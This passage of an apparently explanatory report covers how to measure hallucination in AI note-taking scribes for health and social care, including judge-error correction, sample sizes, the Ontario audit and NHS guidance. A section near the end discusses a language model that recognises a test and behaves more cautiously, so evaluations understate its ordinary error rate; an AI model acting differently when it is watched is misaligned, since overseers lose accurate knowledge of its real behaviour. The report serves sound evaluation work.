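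The correction can also give an impossible result. If the judge flags 4% of claims when its false alarm rate should be 5%, the formula gives a negative hallucination rate. The divisor, which is 0.85 in the example, approaches zero as the judge approaches random guessing, and small errors in the other numbers then cause very large errors in the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the divisor, which statisticians call Youden's J.

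A judge's J can depend on which model's answers it grades. In Fiedler's test with biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's calibration for another can make the better model look worse. The council should therefore recalibrate the judge whenever the vendor changes the model. It should also calibrate separately for neutral and insistent requests, since the judge may miss a confident invention more easily than a hesitant one.

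Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, works better when the judge is poor. It starts with the error rate that people found in a hand-checked sample, then adjusts that rate using the difference between the judge's results on the full test and on the sample. PPI++ requires a new hand-checked sample for every system, but the simpler correction is also safest when used that way.

Overall agreement with people isn't enough for the simpler formula, because a council would need separate rates for missed hallucinations and false alarms. Fan and colleagues report the combined figure for HalluHard, 87.9% agreement on whether sources supported the claims. The roughly 120 claims they checked by hand also came from only ten answers. If claims from the same answer had a correlation of 0.2, the sample would provide about as much information as 38 independent claims.

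*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to combine the correction with clustering. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. They drew papers at random with replacement 10,000 times, keeping all the comments on a paper together. Each time, they also varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity within their uncertainty and repeated the correction. They took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The council can do the same by drawing interviews instead of papers.

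### What published evaluations have measured

Few published evaluations meet most of these requirements. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which only two tested a model on data from other institutions and only one analysed risks to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%.

Dementia research has a similar gap. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* found that only two of 11 studies had measured hallucination. One counted invented scores on a common test of memory and thinking, and found three from GPT-4 and 27 from LLaMA-2. The other found no fabrications in answers to 60 questions from caregivers, but that is too few questions to rule out a rate as high as 5%.

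Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 AI scribes, which write notes from recorded appointments. The province had approved all 20 for doctors to buy. Staff from Ontario Health and the provincial Ministry of Health ran the tests (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026). According to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, nine of the scribes hallucinated patient information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed important details. CP24 (2026) reports that most recorded the wrong drug and that some invented referrals or blood tests.

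The tests covered whole products, which is more realistic than testing a model alone, but used only two simulated conversations. That was enough to identify bad tools but far too few to show that the others were reliable. A scribe with no hallucinations in two conversations could still hallucinate in up to 78% of all conversations. The definition of an omission also seems to vary, since the C.D. Howe Institute reports incomplete notes from 30% of vendors rather than 17 in 20.

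Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, objects that the tests covered 2024-era scribes and that serious deployments assume a clinician will review the notes (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). He's right that the results may not describe current products, but relying on review is only reasonable if someone has measured how many errors reviewers miss.

A fair test should also measure errors in reports that people write without the assistant. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which covers hospital records for poisoned patients, physicians averaged 0.28 fabrications per record, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5.1 and 0.26 for a DeepSeek model. These differences weren't statistically significant. Counting only fabrications would have hidden the models' main weakness, which was omissions. The models averaged 1.45 and 1.62 omissions per record, more than twice the physicians'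 0.68.

In law, the audit by Magesh and colleagues comes closer, but it didn't compare neutral and insistent versions of the same question, and its overall rates count small and serious errors equally.

Evidence from social care is the thinnest. Bruff's team conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, and several interviewees described fabricated text in care records. Bruff said nobody can tell how often this happens, because councils tend to evaluate the tools separately and to measure time saved rather than the quality of the records. Some councils had done much more thorough evaluations, and others wanted to but couldn't afford it.

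### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Official guidance covers responsibility and process more than error rates. In April 2025, NHS England told organisations that adopt AI scribes to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify the main risks and complete the safety documents that its DCB0160 standard requires, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). In the second version, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England promised templates for hazard logs and safety cases in early 2026, along with a consistent approach to evaluation. That approach would help a great deal if it specified the unit, the sample size and the kinds of request to test.

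Further guidance in April 2026 required staff to check and correct a scribe's output before adding it to a patient's record. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that the guidance recommends additional checks in more complex cases, such as translation. Professionals remain fully responsible for the accuracy of the record.

An AI scribe counts as a medical device in the UK if it produces summaries for a medical purpose, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The regulator, the MHRA, has studied hallucination in its AI Airlock, a programme that tests ways to regulate medical AI. The *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* states that the programme's findings will inform the country's National AI Commission.

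The tools social workers use may not meet the medical rules. Bruff said that some councils ban AI transcription in statutory work while others encourage it, and that some police forces ban it from meetings with social workers and children. His colleague Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, calls for proper regulation, testing and guidance. Ontario's regulator for social workers published *Practice Notes* (2026) on AI in October after questions from members.

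The Ontario auditor's recommendations come closest to asking for a statistical test. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* lists them. The ministry should confirm that vendors test on samples that are large enough and represent the province's population. The province's purchasing agency should give accuracy more weight, set minimum passing thresholds, and require scribes to make users confirm that they have reviewed each note. Any threshold has to account for sample size, because otherwise a vendor could pass by testing ten reports and finding no serious errors. "No more than 1% of reports with a serious error" should therefore mean that the upper confidence limit is below 1%.

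### If the model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. If it becomes more cautious, the test will understate the hallucination rate in ordinary use. The pain experiment may have this problem. Its neutral sentences come from a standard published list, which a model may have seen in training, and a request to rate pain from a sentence about a canoe looks odd even without that exposure. Some of the abstentions could have come from recognizing a test rather than from careful reading.

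The test is still useful because a system that invents findings even in an obvious test is unsafe, but a clean result is harder to interpret. The council can remove the most obvious clues by using real audio, ordinary names and the product's normal form, and by changing only one part of an otherwise complete interview. It can also add fictional clients to the normal workload, as long as staff can remove them before anyone acts on the reports. If the assistant abstains much less often for these clients than in the formal test, the formal results make it look safer than it is.

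The best check is to compare real reports with their recordings, so after release the council should do this for a random sample every month. Relying on complaints or counts of social workers' edits would miss errors that nobody reported or corrected. The sample has to be large enough to include rare errors. If 1% of reports contain a serious error, a sample of 50 has only a 40% chance of including one, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

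Automatic monitoring can't replace this sample. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied 100 generated conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of them, but human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The correction for judge error can't recover the true rate when the check misses every defect.

In 125 of a later set of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote notes about suspected bugs. The developers had connected the pass-or-fail check only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the notes did not affect the result. A council should therefore plant some known hallucinations in its monitoring system and confirm that each one reaches a person who can correct the record.
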